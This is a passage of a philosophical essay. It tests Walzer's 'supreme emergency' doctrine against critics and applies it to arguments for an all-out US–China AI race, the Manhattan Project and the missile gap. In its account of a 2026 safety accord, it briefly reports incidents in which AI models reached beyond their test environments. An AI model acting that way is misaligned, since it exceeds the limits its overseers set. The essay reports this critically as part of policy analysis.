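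That leaves extermination and enslavement. Primoratz drops enslavement because the word covers everything from ancient slavery to life in Eastern Europe during the Cold War, and because enslaved people can hope for freedom, whereas extermination cannot be reversed. He adds the violent expulsion of an entire people from its land, which he thinks ends its shared life almost as effectively as killing it. He complains that Walzer overlooked this, although Walzer's list of possible defeats includes the exile of millions. Primoratz calls extermination and expulsion moral disasters, and he thinks only these could justify deliberate attacks on civilians.

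He also asks for much better evidence. He objects that Walzer, in his wager, takes the enormity of the threat seriously but not the enormity of the means. The reasons for believing that killing civilians will work, and that nothing else will, "must be very strong indeed". Leaders who lack such reasons must not kill civilians, even if their situation is desperate.

Britain in 1940 does not meet this test, because Germany was not about to exterminate or expel the British. Nathanson had used the same fact against Walzer's narrower descriptions, and Primoratz replies that the example was a bad one. Elsewhere he calls the bombing campaign an unmitigated atrocity. In his encyclopedia entry he concedes that history may contain no case that meets his conditions, which is why he calls the killing of civilians "almost absolutely wrong".

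His line is somewhat less clear than he suggests. Expelled peoples sometimes return, and slavery that lasts for generations can destroy a people without any massacre. The demand for evidence restricts the exception more than the list of disasters does. It is also harder to argue with, because anyone who proposes to kill thousands of innocent people should at least be able to explain how it will help.

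### Keeping civilian immunity without the exception

Bellamy thinks nobody could give that explanation. He bases much of his case on Antoine-Henri Jomini, a nineteenth-century Swiss strategist whose principles still influence military planning. Jomini advised commanders to take the initiative, strike the enemy's weak points, concentrate their effort and follow up their victories. Attacks on cities do none of this. They leave the enemy's army free to manoeuvre and use up firepower that a country in a supreme emergency cannot spare. Any damage to industry or morale comes slowly, so such attacks are a poor answer to an imminent threat. In Bellamy's view, the danger of 1940 and 1941 ended because the German air force failed to win control of the skies over Britain. He finds it hard to recall any war that one side won by killing civilians.

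Bellamy answers Orend's charge that an absolute rule is unrealistic and irresponsible by relaxing a different rule. Walzer normally asks soldiers to accept extra risk in order to spare civilians, and Bellamy would lift this requirement in a supreme emergency. Pilots could fly higher to avoid anti-aircraft fire, even though their bombs would be less accurate, and commanders could compensate by sending more aircraft with more bombs. Soldiers in doubt could treat a person as a combatant. Bellamy would even allow small nuclear weapons against concentrations of enemy troops. But the target must always be a military one of sufficient importance, and civilian deaths must never be the means of victory, so the fire-bombing of city centres would remain forbidden.

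Bellamy's alternative to Walzer's exception could kill a great many people. He admits he cannot prove it would kill fewer than Walzer's exception, but he thinks it likely, because it rules out the worst city raids and the cycle of revenge they start. Neu, in *The supreme emergency of war*, denies that intention makes the difference. He argues that anyone with moral reasons to do something that will foreseeably kill innocent people already faces a supreme emergency. If Neu is right, Bellamy's alternative still requires the hard choice, but about different victims.

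Bellamy's claim that better alternatives always exist is also empirical, and it is more convincing for countries with armies than for people without them. An unarmed minority facing genocide may have no military target within reach. But it is also unlikely to have a bomber fleet, so the communities most likely to face a supreme emergency are probably the least able to use the exception.

### Misjudgement and abuse

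Even if Walzer is right in principle that leaders should kill civilians to save their community in some rare situation, it might be a mistake to tell them so. Coady wrote in 2021, in a passage the encyclopedia entry quotes, that the plea of supreme emergency is "too dangerous to be allowed" as a public defence of terrorism, even if genuine cases hardly ever occur.

Nathanson's version is the most developed. He defends an absolute ban on attacking civilians as the rule that would have the best results if people adopted it. The idea of a supreme emergency is vague, so people will apply it to suit themselves, and allowing exceptions tells everyone that such attacks are sometimes acceptable. Many Americans would have found the phrase apt after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which came nowhere near Walzer's standard, and he suspects that Osama bin Laden's supporters felt equally threatened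 by the United States. Bellamy thinks that Serb leaders in the 1990s could have pleaded a supreme emergency in Bosnia and Kosovo, because from their point of view defeat would bring massacre and expulsion. He doesn't find the plea plausible, but Walzer's doctrine allows them to make it. (Whether a country's enemies may use the same doctrine is a large question in its own right.)

Richard Brandt and Brad Hooker also judge rules by their results, but they disagree with Nathanson about which rule is best. They think a good moral code would require people to prevent a grave enough disaster, even by breaking its other rules. Primoratz replies to Nathanson by imagining a people about to be exterminated who are told that only an attack on enemy civilians could save them, but that they must not attack because others might later misuse the precedent. He doubts that they would have a good moral reason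 to accept their fate.

That is hard to answer if the people really are in that position, but the abuse objection is mostly about leaders who wrongly believe they are. Suppose ten governments claim a supreme emergency and only one is right. Publicly permitting the exception might save that one community, but it would also help the other nine justify killing civilians for nothing. Leaders can't tell which group they belong to, and the British record is not reassuring. Churchill first used the phrase for the Norwegian minelaying, and the bombing of cities grew after the real danger had passed.

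The abuse objection concerns which rule to teach and enforce. It does not show that a leader who broke the ban in a genuine emergency would have acted wrongly. A country could keep the ban absolute in law and military training, and still forgive someone who broke it and turned out to be right.

### Limits other than civilian immunity

The charges of inconsistency are the easiest to answer. Walzer's defenders can admit that the ban on killing civilians has an exception, and they can extend that exception to stateless peoples as well as states. An absolute ban remains a plausible position, though it requires people to accept almost any loss. The two strongest objections are practical. Defenders of the exception have not produced a convincing case in which killing civilians was the only way to avert a catastrophe and was likely to work, and governments are poor judges of their own emergencies.

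Absolutism concerns the deliberate killing of innocent people, and few philosophers would extend it to most other limits, such as laws on neutral waters, public spending or official secrecy. Torture is an exception. Calo, in *Torture, Necessity, and Supreme Emergency*, describes the ban on it as one of the most settled rules in law and ethics, and Rawls thought it held even in a supreme emergency. A lesser danger may be enough to justify breaking less important rules. *Even Dirtier Hands in War* treats supreme emergency as just one important case of justified rights violation, which needs no special rules. If that is right, a government that wants to set aside an ordinary regulation can argue that the benefit outweighs the harm and that no better option exists, and calling the situation a supreme emergency would not strengthen its argument.

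It is harder to classify safety constraints on AI, meaning the tests, release conditions, laws and commitments that slow its development to reduce harm. Someone who relaxes them may endanger a great many people but does not intend to kill anyone. Bellamy's proposal offers some support for relaxing them in an emergency, since he lets leaders take greater risks with civilian lives. But he has in mind a country already under attack, and the people at risk live near military targets whose destruction would directly weaken the attacker.

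The practical objections apply at least as strongly to these lesser limits. The deaths from a bombing raid are hard to hide, but the harm from a cancelled safety test may appear years later or not at all, so a government that misjudged the emergency might never find out. Primoratz asks for very strong reasons because killing civilians is so terrible, which suggests that weaker reasons would do for a milder measure. Although skipping a safety test looks mild, the evidence needed to justify it depends on the worst that the untested system could do.

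## How is emergency reasoning used to argue for an all-out AI race?

Reconstructed on its advocates' behalf, the emergency argument for an AI race has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The most advanced AI will give a decisive advantage to whichever state has it first.
2. A hostile rival may get it first.
3. That would be a catastrophe, and nobody could reverse it.
4. Only speed can prevent it.
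5. Limits that cost speed must therefore yield.

The conclusion also depends on the supreme emergency doctrine's premise that a grave enough danger entitles a government to override limits it would otherwise have to respect. Advocates seldom state this premise. Someone who rejects it could accept all four numbered premises and conclude only that the country should work very hard on AI.

The argument covers most of the doctrine's conditions. Proponents use the claims about decisive advantage and catastrophe to argue for gravity, and the claim about the rival to argue for imminence. The claim about speed has to establish both necessity and a prospect of success. The argument leaves out when the emergency would end.

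### Who holds the premises

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, comes closest to holding all four in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. The chapter on government, *IV. The Project*, predicts that a lead of months in superintelligence could be decisive in a war, and that the entire American arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. Aschenbrenner puts AGI in the same category as nuclear weapons, although he expects it to have many civilian uses.

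On the second premise, advocates describe two dangers. One is that China builds the technology first. David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", said in June 2026 that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. The other is theft, which worries Aschenbrenner more. He thinks security at the American companies is so poor that China could copy their algorithms and their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Working faster does not help against theft, and it benefits China too if China can steal whatever American companies build.

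Aschenbrenner also explicitly describes the catastrophe. In an earlier chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he writes that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" and argues that superintelligence could make a dictator's rule permanent by removing the usual threats to it.

Officials usually say much less about what losing would mean. The White House's executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025) says that leadership in AI will promote American security and "dominance across many domains". Sacks warned of losing the race without describing what would follow. A country can lose its dominance without being conquered or enslaved, so these statements don't amount to the third premise. A listener who already fears a Chinese superintelligence may assume that premise anyway.

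Sacks argued for speed, saying that "every month counts". The December order likewise says that American companies need freedom from cumbersome regulation to win. Aschenbrenner also wants speed, but in the hope that the United States will gain a lead large enough to "spend" part of it on solving safety problems before going further.

### Aschenbrenner's government project

Aschenbrenner predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will be running some form of AGI project. He compares this with the early months of Covid-19, when most American officials ignored the disease until it was very close, and then Congress appropriated trillions of dollars within weeks. He expects frightening demonstrations of AI to have the same effect. The leading companies would then merge their efforts, more or less voluntarily, Congress would pay for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move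 to a secure site. The companies might remain private contractors, as Boeing is.

Secrecy is central to the plan. *Situational Awareness* calls for extreme vetting of researchers, constant monitoring, work inside secure rooms and "reduced freedom to leave". But Aschenbrenner wants Congress involved, unlike in the Manhattan Project, the crash program that built the atomic bomb largely without Congress's knowledge. He suggests that the Senate confirm key officials.

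He says his main claim, that the project will happen whether or not anyone likes it, is "not normative, but descriptive". But he also calls the project the only sane option and says that starting earlier would be better, so the essay is a recommendation as well as a forecast.

It is less clear that he accepts the argument's conclusion. He thinks regulation would be too slow for a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, and that managing this period will be "more like fighting a war". But he wants the government in charge partly because competing companies might neglect safety. In one of his examples, officials see ambiguous warning signs about the next system and consider delaying its training for three months. Then intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the current system and is racing ahead. He does not say what the officials should do, whereas someone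 who accepted that limits must yield would tell them to go ahead with the training.

The emergency Aschenbrenner describes also lies mostly in the future. He writes that the country "will be faced with the most extraordinary national security exigency", but he wants preparations to begin years before. Better locks and more planning need no special justification, but restricting people's freedom to leave their jobs is harder to justify before the emergency arrives. He expects the exceptional period to end, with companies free to pursue civilian applications once "the initial peril has passed", but he doesn't say how to tell when it has.

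### The Manhattan Project comparison

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to study the security implications of trade with China, made a similar proposal in November 2024. The first recommendation in its annual report was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Congress would give the executive branch the authority to sign multiyear contracts, along with funding for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The Commission also wanted the Secretary of Defense to give AI-related goods a DX rating, the highest priority in defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first.

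The recommended measures amount to funding and priority treatment. They do not include suspending any law or safety requirement, and Congress is free to ignore the recommendation.

The Department of Energy, whose laboratories partly descend from the wartime project, used the same comparison in 2025. Chris Wright, the Energy Secretary, called the race for AI dominance "the next Manhattan project" while the department was looking for data centre sites on its land. In November President Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, a program to use AI in scientific research. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Trump, 2025), describes the country as "in a race for global technology dominance" and likens the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition.

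The order's requirements are much more ordinary. The department must connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for training AI models and running automated experiments. It had 60 days to list at least twenty scientific challenges, in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and new materials, and 270 days to show the platform working on at least one of them. The order sets no goal of reaching AGI before China, and its spending depends on what Congress appropriates. Executive Gov reports that Wright compared the mission to the Apollo program as well as the Manhattan Project. Apollo is probably the better comparison, because it was an expensive project with a deadline but was not presented as a way to save the country from imminent destruction.

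### The White House in 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) attributes American leadership to talent and to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The order nevertheless gave federal agencies more to do. The fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists the cyber defence of military and civilian government systems among the priorities. The order also set up a voluntary arrangement for companies to share certain advanced models before release.

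At the United Nations General Assembly in September, Trump argued that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. On 29 September he signed an order telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead. The order applies the new name to everything that US law already defines as AI, including systems that merely make predictions or recommendations (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The term therefore covers far more than superintelligence in the usual sense. The president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a proper definition for Congress. Existing rules, contracts and grants keep the old wording. The order does not direct agencies to build anything faster.

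The accord that Trump signed the same day with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia asks companies to accept more safety constraints. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers:

- controls within the company to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons
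- an internal team to check that those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board of directors to oversee all of this.

The accord also calls for companies to keep their models from breaking into other systems. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

The accord is voluntary and adds no regulatory requirements, though it says the measures might one day become law. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) reports that Trump called it morally binding and "almost like a constitution". He also said AI companies should police themselves. A company could abandon its promises under competitive pressure without breaking any law, so the accord is compatible with a race. But a government that believed every safety measure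 had to give way to the race would have had no reason to ask for these promises.

On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. The other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. In a statement quoted in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Trump said the group would ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", protect Americans' interests and improve their lives. He said many people considered superintelligence bigger than the Industrial Revolution.

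Despite its name, the Force is a task force that reports to the president and his chief of staff, and it does not run a crash program. It has 120 days to write a report on the technology's risks and opportunities. It also aims to prevent overregulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). The Force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that it also told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

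None of these documents is known to claim an emergency over AI. A president who declares a national emergency normally cites the relevant statute in the order's opening lines, but the orders of November 2025, December 2025 and June 2026 open by citing the president's general authority under the Constitution and the laws. Trump declared an emergency over energy supply in January 2025, but in a separate legal instrument. The administration claims that the United States is ahead in AI and should stay there, whereas Britain in 1940 claimed that it might soon cease to exist.

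### Which limits are supposed to yield?

Safety testing is the limit most directly at issue. In June, Sacks warned that an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve AI models much as the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, could lose the race. Under an earlier draft of the June order, the government would have asked companies for access to advanced models 90 days before release. Trump signed a version that shortened this to a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A month still allows some testing, and the headline suggests that business concerns influenced the change at least as much as China did.

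For regulation more generally, the clearest example is the December 2025 order, which uses the race as a reason to attack state AI laws. It directed the Attorney General to create a task force to challenge such laws in court and put some states at risk of losing federal broadband money. It also called for a national law to override state rules, except on certain subjects such as child safety. At the signing of the September accord, the vice president also preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

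Advocates of racing China disagree about how open AI development should be. Aschenbrenner wants to keep algorithms secret and opposes releasing the most advanced models openly, because China could use them with less caution and "take over the world". The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also presents AI as a race to be won, but it encourages companies to release open models, partly so that other countries will adopt American technology.

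Environmental review matters because data centres need land and enormous amounts of electricity. Executive Gov notes that Trump issued an order in July 2025 to speed up authorisation of data centres on federal land. The order also told agencies to look for categories of data centre work that could skip detailed review under the National Environmental Policy Act, the main federal law requiring agencies to study environmental effects. In 2024, Jacob Helberg, a member of the US-China Commission, suggested that easier permits would help the United States race to AGI.

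### The corporate version

Companies can make a similar argument about their competitors. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safety measures. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research, which could make the world less safe. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

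Anthropic kept some safety constraints. The new policy includes published risk reports and goals for improving safety, and it still allows for a delay if Anthropic is leading the race and judges the danger of catastrophe significant. Anthropic's rivals are mostly other American companies, so the argument does not depend on a hostile state.

Anthropic's reasoning resembles an emergency argument in one important way, because the company accepts that a pause might be valuable but says that its competitors' behaviour makes pausing alone a mistake. However, it argues that stopping alone would not make anyone safer, rather than that a company may do something terrible to save itself, which is the possibility that troubled Coady. If stopping alone would not have helped, the commitment had lost its purpose and there was no need to override it. If it would have helped, Anthropic gave up a useful limit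 because it wrongly predicted what its competitors would do. Outsiders have little way to check, since nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had paused.

### High priority or no limits?

Much of the race rhetoric is compatible with ordinary limits. A government can spend heavily on AI, give it priority in procurement and put the director of national intelligence in charge of a task force without claiming that any rule no longer applies. The Commission's recommendation and the Genesis Mission consist mostly of measures like these. People may think them wasteful or provocative, but justifying them does not require the supreme emergency doctrine.

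The White House's arguments against regulation go further, but they are usually arguments that the regulation is bad. A government should repeal an unnecessary and expensive rule regardless of what China is building. People who use emergency reasoning accept that a rule is good in normal times but argue that it must be set aside anyway. One way to distinguish the two positions is to ask whether the advocate would want the rule back if the rival disappeared. The White House presumably would not, since the June 2026 order praises the removal of "bureaucratic constraints" as a source of innovation in its own right. Anthropic's stated reasons suggest that it would be more willing to pause if its competitors did too.

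Sacks's remark about an FDA for AI is harder to classify. He may think such an agency would be a bad idea in any circumstances. But the reason he gave, that the United States had only a few months' lead, is also addressed to people who think the agency would otherwise be worthwhile. In effect, he asks them to give up a safety measure because of the rival, without claiming that defeat would be a catastrophe or explaining why no safer way of keeping the lead would work. Walzer complained that people at war use the word "emergency" to avoid this kind of scrutiny. In the AI debate, the much less alarming word "race" can have the same effect.

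## Were the atomic bomb project and the missile race answers to real emergencies?

Advocates of an AI race often cite the Manhattan Project because it succeeded. Critics cite it too, often together with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when many Americans believed the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. In both cases Americans sped up a weapons program because they mistakenly feared that a totalitarian enemy was ahead.

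The atomic bomb project and the missile race were efforts to build weapons, so neither tests the most troubling thing the supreme emergency doctrine permits, which is killing civilians. They are better evidence about whether a government can tell when it is in an emergency, and whether it will stop building when the emergency is over.

### The fear of a German bomb

German scientists were the first to split a heavy atom, and physicists who had fled the Nazis feared that a German bomb might follow. In August 1939 Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to urge an American program. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*, dates the peak of American fear to mid-1942. That June Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission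 bombs on us in 1943", a year before the first American bombs were due.

Compton had seen no intelligence about German work, so he assumed that German physicists were as good as American ones. That was reasonable, but his conclusion also supported more money for his own laboratory. The United States moved from research to production at about this time.

Germany made the opposite choice in the same year. Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, gives three reasons. The physicists and Albert Speer, the armaments minister, expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany was short of labour and raw materials. And Werner Heisenberg, the program's leading scientist, could not guarantee that a nuclear explosion wouldn't set fire to the atmosphere. Wellerstein adds that the Germans thought the Americans were very unlikely to succeed either. Germany continued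 a modest program of reactor research.

The Allies learned gradually that Germany was not close to building a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, set up a dedicated intelligence group only in late 1943, more than a year after production had begun. By the end of 1943 the British, who had a spy in German scientific publishing, had concluded that the German work was making no real progress. Heisenberg's movements were too easy to follow for someone working on a secret weapon, and there was no sign of the huge factories a bomb would need. Groves agreed that a German weapon was unlikely, but wrote in January 1944 that "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion".

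The best evidence about a German bomb came from the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies through Europe. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, examined German papers and laboratories, questioned scientists and had river water tested for radioactivity. In November 1944 he concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Years later, in a statement quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, he called the documents found at Strasbourg "irrefutable". He was less sure at the time, according to Wellerstein, and Groves was not convinced until the Allies had seized the German scientists and their equipment in the spring of 1945.

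### Why the work went on

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had joined the project to deter Hitler from using a bomb. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 memoir, describes a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. The remark shocked Rotblat, since thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day in the war against Germany. But he did not leave yet because, as he later explained in a passage quoted in the biographical essay *Joseph Rotblat*, he could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut.

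When Joseph Rotblat learned in late 1944 that Germany had given up its bomb project, he asked to go home. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick file accusing him of spying. Rotblat disproved its main claims, and the chief conceded that the file was worthless but still ordered him not to discuss his reasons for leaving. They agreed that he would say he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed on Christmas Eve, the only scientist to leave because Germany had given up, and his colleagues did not learn the real reason.

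According to Rotblat, the most common reason other scientists stayed was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove correct. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work.

None of these reasons involves a German bomb. The argument about American lives at least concerns a real war, although Walzer rejected it as a justification for Hiroshima. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime science, told Roosevelt as early as June 1943 that the program's emphasis would change if the target were Japan. Wellerstein describes a gradual shift from building a deterrent to building a first-strike weapon for use against a country without nuclear arms.

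A country still at war may finish a weapon it has nearly built without claiming an emergency. But it then has to justify the weapon on ordinary grounds and can no longer appeal to the danger that persuaded people to start. Nobody seems to have decided beforehand what evidence would show that the original emergency was over. Groves held that the project had to assume a German bomb until no doubt remained, a standard that only Germany's defeat could meet. Wellerstein writes that the possibility of a German bomb was so unacceptable that "it could be used to justify nearly anything".

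### Igniting the atmosphere

The Americans shared Heisenberg's worry about igniting the atmosphere. According to Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the project's physicists thought a runaway reaction in the air was improbable, but three of them were assigned to look more closely because it would have ended life on Earth. They found that ignition was very unlikely, but they ended their report by saying that further work was "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

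The project tested its first bomb in July 1945. Scientists now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, but Häggström argues that the people in charge did not know this for certain at the time. He compares this to OpenAI's 2023 report on its model GPT-4. In the report, OpenAI concluded that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, and called for further research. It published the report alongside the model's release.

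The written report that Häggström cites dates from 1946, so no one is known to have read the warning in its last sentence and ignored it before the test. The project's leaders also deserve some credit for taking a strange and embarrassing possibility seriously enough to have it checked. However, the people who checked it worked for the project, and secrecy kept independent physicists from looking for mistakes.

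The timing is harder to defend. In 1942 someone could have argued that a tiny risk to the whole world was worth taking to stop Hitler from getting the bomb first. That argument no longer applied by July 1945, because Germany had surrendered in May. The project accepted whatever risk remained in order to win a war against Japan that the Allies were already winning.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. In November, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year sooner with a crash program. The United States planned to have 65 by 1961. American strategists feared that a surprise attack could destroy their bombers on the ground and leave the country unable to retaliate.

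The evidence for the figure of 500 ICBMs was poor. A chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan, reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the affair, traces the figure to an earlier scare about bombers. The Air Force had assumed that the Soviets wanted to destroy a long list of American targets, calculated that this would take about 500 bombers, and assumed that the factory in Moscow made its planes in batches of ten. CIA economists studied the tail numbers in photographs and found some ending in 10 to 14 and 20 to 24 but none ending in 15 to 19, which meant that the batches were of five. When the bombers did not appear, Air Force analysts kept the number and changed "bombers" to "ICBMs".

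An estimate approved in February 1960 was lower but still much too high. The projections below are for launchers, and the second column gives the numbers American analysts established later.

| Date | Actual | Air Force | Most agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

Army and Navy analysts, using the same data, expected far fewer Soviet missiles than the Air Force did. Few people believed them, partly because a small Soviet force would have shifted money from the Air Force to the Army and Navy. The Air Force had the opposite incentive. President Eisenhower was sceptical of the missile gap because he had asked an aide to find out why the Soviet bombers predicted earlier had never appeared. But much of his evidence came from secret spy flights, which he couldn't mention to his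 critics in Congress.

Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, was then an analyst at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force. He and his colleagues thought they were working to prevent a nuclear Pearl Harbor. After 1958 they no longer received the agencies' joint estimates, only the Air Force's. Kaplan writes that they tested their conclusions against assumptions of 150 or 250 Soviet missiles, which they considered cautious, and did not know that some agencies expected only 50.

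Satellite photographs and a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, settled the question of Soviet missile strength in 1961. Ellsberg told The Real News Network that he saw the new estimate at the Pentagon that September, through a breach of security, and learned that the Soviets had four ICBMs, but could not tell RAND. The State Department's text of the estimate, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), gives 10 to 25 launchers, with the Air Force dissenting at about 50. Analysts later confirmed that there were four, so Ellsberg may have heard a lower figure informally or combined the two in memory. The difference hardly affects the main point, since even 25 launchers were too few for a disarming first strike.

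The American build-up continued anyway. According to Ellsberg, officials reviewing the new numbers asked whether the planned American forces were adequate, but not whether they were excessive. He says Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, privately thought about 400 missiles would be enough but settled on 1,000 because Congress would not have accepted fewer. Ellsberg also recalls a presidential adviser who valued the missile program as a way to stimulate the economy.

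Even if the missile gap had been real, a missile race would not have been the only answer. The danger was that American bombers were vulnerable, and the Air Force could reduce that danger by spreading them among more bases and keeping some in the air, as it had begun to do. The Navy was also building missile submarines, which the Soviets could not easily find. The case for matching an imagined Soviet force missile for missile was therefore weak by the standard of necessity from the start.

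### Mistaken races and missed threats

Belfield argues that both sprints rested on a mistake and made the world more dangerous. He thinks the Manhattan Project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade, and the missile scare large ICBM forces by about five years. If the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953, he suggests, international control might have had a better chance. He worries that well-meaning AI researchers will one day perceive an "AGI gap" and support a sprint against a rival who isn't sprinting. He advises them to look first for evidence of a rival's sprint, such as top scientists who suddenly stop publishing, unusual use of computing power, or large government spending. He also advises them to be suspicious of secrecy, which in both his cases kept the mistake from being corrected.

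His account of the missile race is a little too simple. He says the Soviets decided against an ICBM build-up in 1958. The September 1961 estimate suggests that they decided against deploying many of their clumsy first model while they worked urgently on a better one. The number of Soviet ICBM launchers then rose from 4 to 91 in the two years after mid-1961, so the Soviets were in a race, but they were behind. They also had an estimated 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, mostly within reach of Western Europe. His dates for what would have happened otherwise are guesses, as he more or less admits.

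Readers of the essay raised a more basic objection, that Belfield judges people in hindsight. In 1942 nobody in America could rule out a German bomb, and a Nazi monopoly would have been appalling. When missing a threat is much worse than a false alarm, it makes sense to act on a modest probability. If missing a real German bomb would have been ten times as bad as racing against an imaginary one, racing made sense if the chance of a real one exceeded one in eleven. Governments also underestimate threats. American officials expected the Soviet Union to need about a decade to build a bomb, but it took four years. Belfield concedes that the scientists were "arguably right, ex ante", meaning on what they knew at the time, and says he offered cautionary tales, not a general pattern.

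This is a good defence of starting the Manhattan Project but a much weaker defence of continuing it. By the same calculation, work should stop once the probability of a real threat falls far enough, and by the end of 1944 it was close to zero. The calculation also depends on false alarms doing fairly little harm. If racing in response to a false alarm is as bad as missing a real threat, racing is justified only when the probability exceeds one half. A false alarm that hastens a nuclear arms race does serious harm, and one that hastens an AI system nobody can control might be as bad as the threat itself.

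The defence also tends to leave out the option of gathering more intelligence. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) attributes the crisis mainly to how strongly Soviet successes in rocketry impressed officials and the public, rather than to the estimates alone. That explanation seems fair, but it is a reason to gather intelligence first. Alsos and the spy satellites cost very little compared with acting on a false belief for years.

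### Where the nuclear comparison fails

American officials still often compare AI development to the Manhattan Project. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that such analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She thinks people have paid too little attention to who controls the technology, how safety works in each field, and the Manhattan Project framing itself.

She finds the nuclear analogy useful up to a point on the question of control. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can make a decision about releasing a model that eventually harms millions of people. But the harm from a release comes later and through other people, who might use the model to attack infrastructure or develop biological weapons. She quotes two experts who write that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of such a technology.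 The Manhattan Project made a few bombs for one government, whereas AI companies sell access to their models to anyone who will pay. A country that wins the AI race may therefore spread both the danger and the advantage to others.

Gibbons wants the government to have more time to deal with these threats, while people who invoke the Manhattan Project usually want to go faster. The historian Adam Tooze (2026) complains in *Against historic normalization* that historical analogies are popular because they are secretly comforting. People remember the nuclear arms race as something the superpowers managed and the West won.

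Checking whether a rival is racing is also harder with AI than the comparison suggests. A nuclear program needed enormous factories, and an ICBM force needed launch pads and railway lines, which satellites could photograph. Satellites can also find large data centres, but photographs do not show how capable the models inside are or what their owners intend to do with them.

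## Can an exception made for war cover a peacetime technology program?

In 1940 Germany had already attacked its neighbours and was bombing Britain. A government that races to build advanced AI in peacetime is responding to something a rival might do later, with technology that may not exist yet. In a January strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026), as the US defence department now calls itself, Secretary Pete Hegseth nevertheless told senior officials to approach risk "as if we were at war". By writing "as if", he conceded that the country was not at war. The memorandum is about how quickly the military adopts AI, including models that companies have already released, and does not propose a race to superintelligence.

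The people at risk are also different. British bombs fell on citizens of the state that posed the threat, while loss of control over an AI system could harm citizens of the country that built it and people in countries outside the race. Walzer is strict about harm to neutral countries. When Germany invaded neutral Belgium in 1914, its chancellor told parliament that "necessity knows no law" and promised to make up for the wrong after the war. Walzer answers that Germany had other ways to defend itself and that its survival was not at stake. Even if neutral countries are mistaken about a danger, he writes, their faults "do not turn them into the resources of the righteous".

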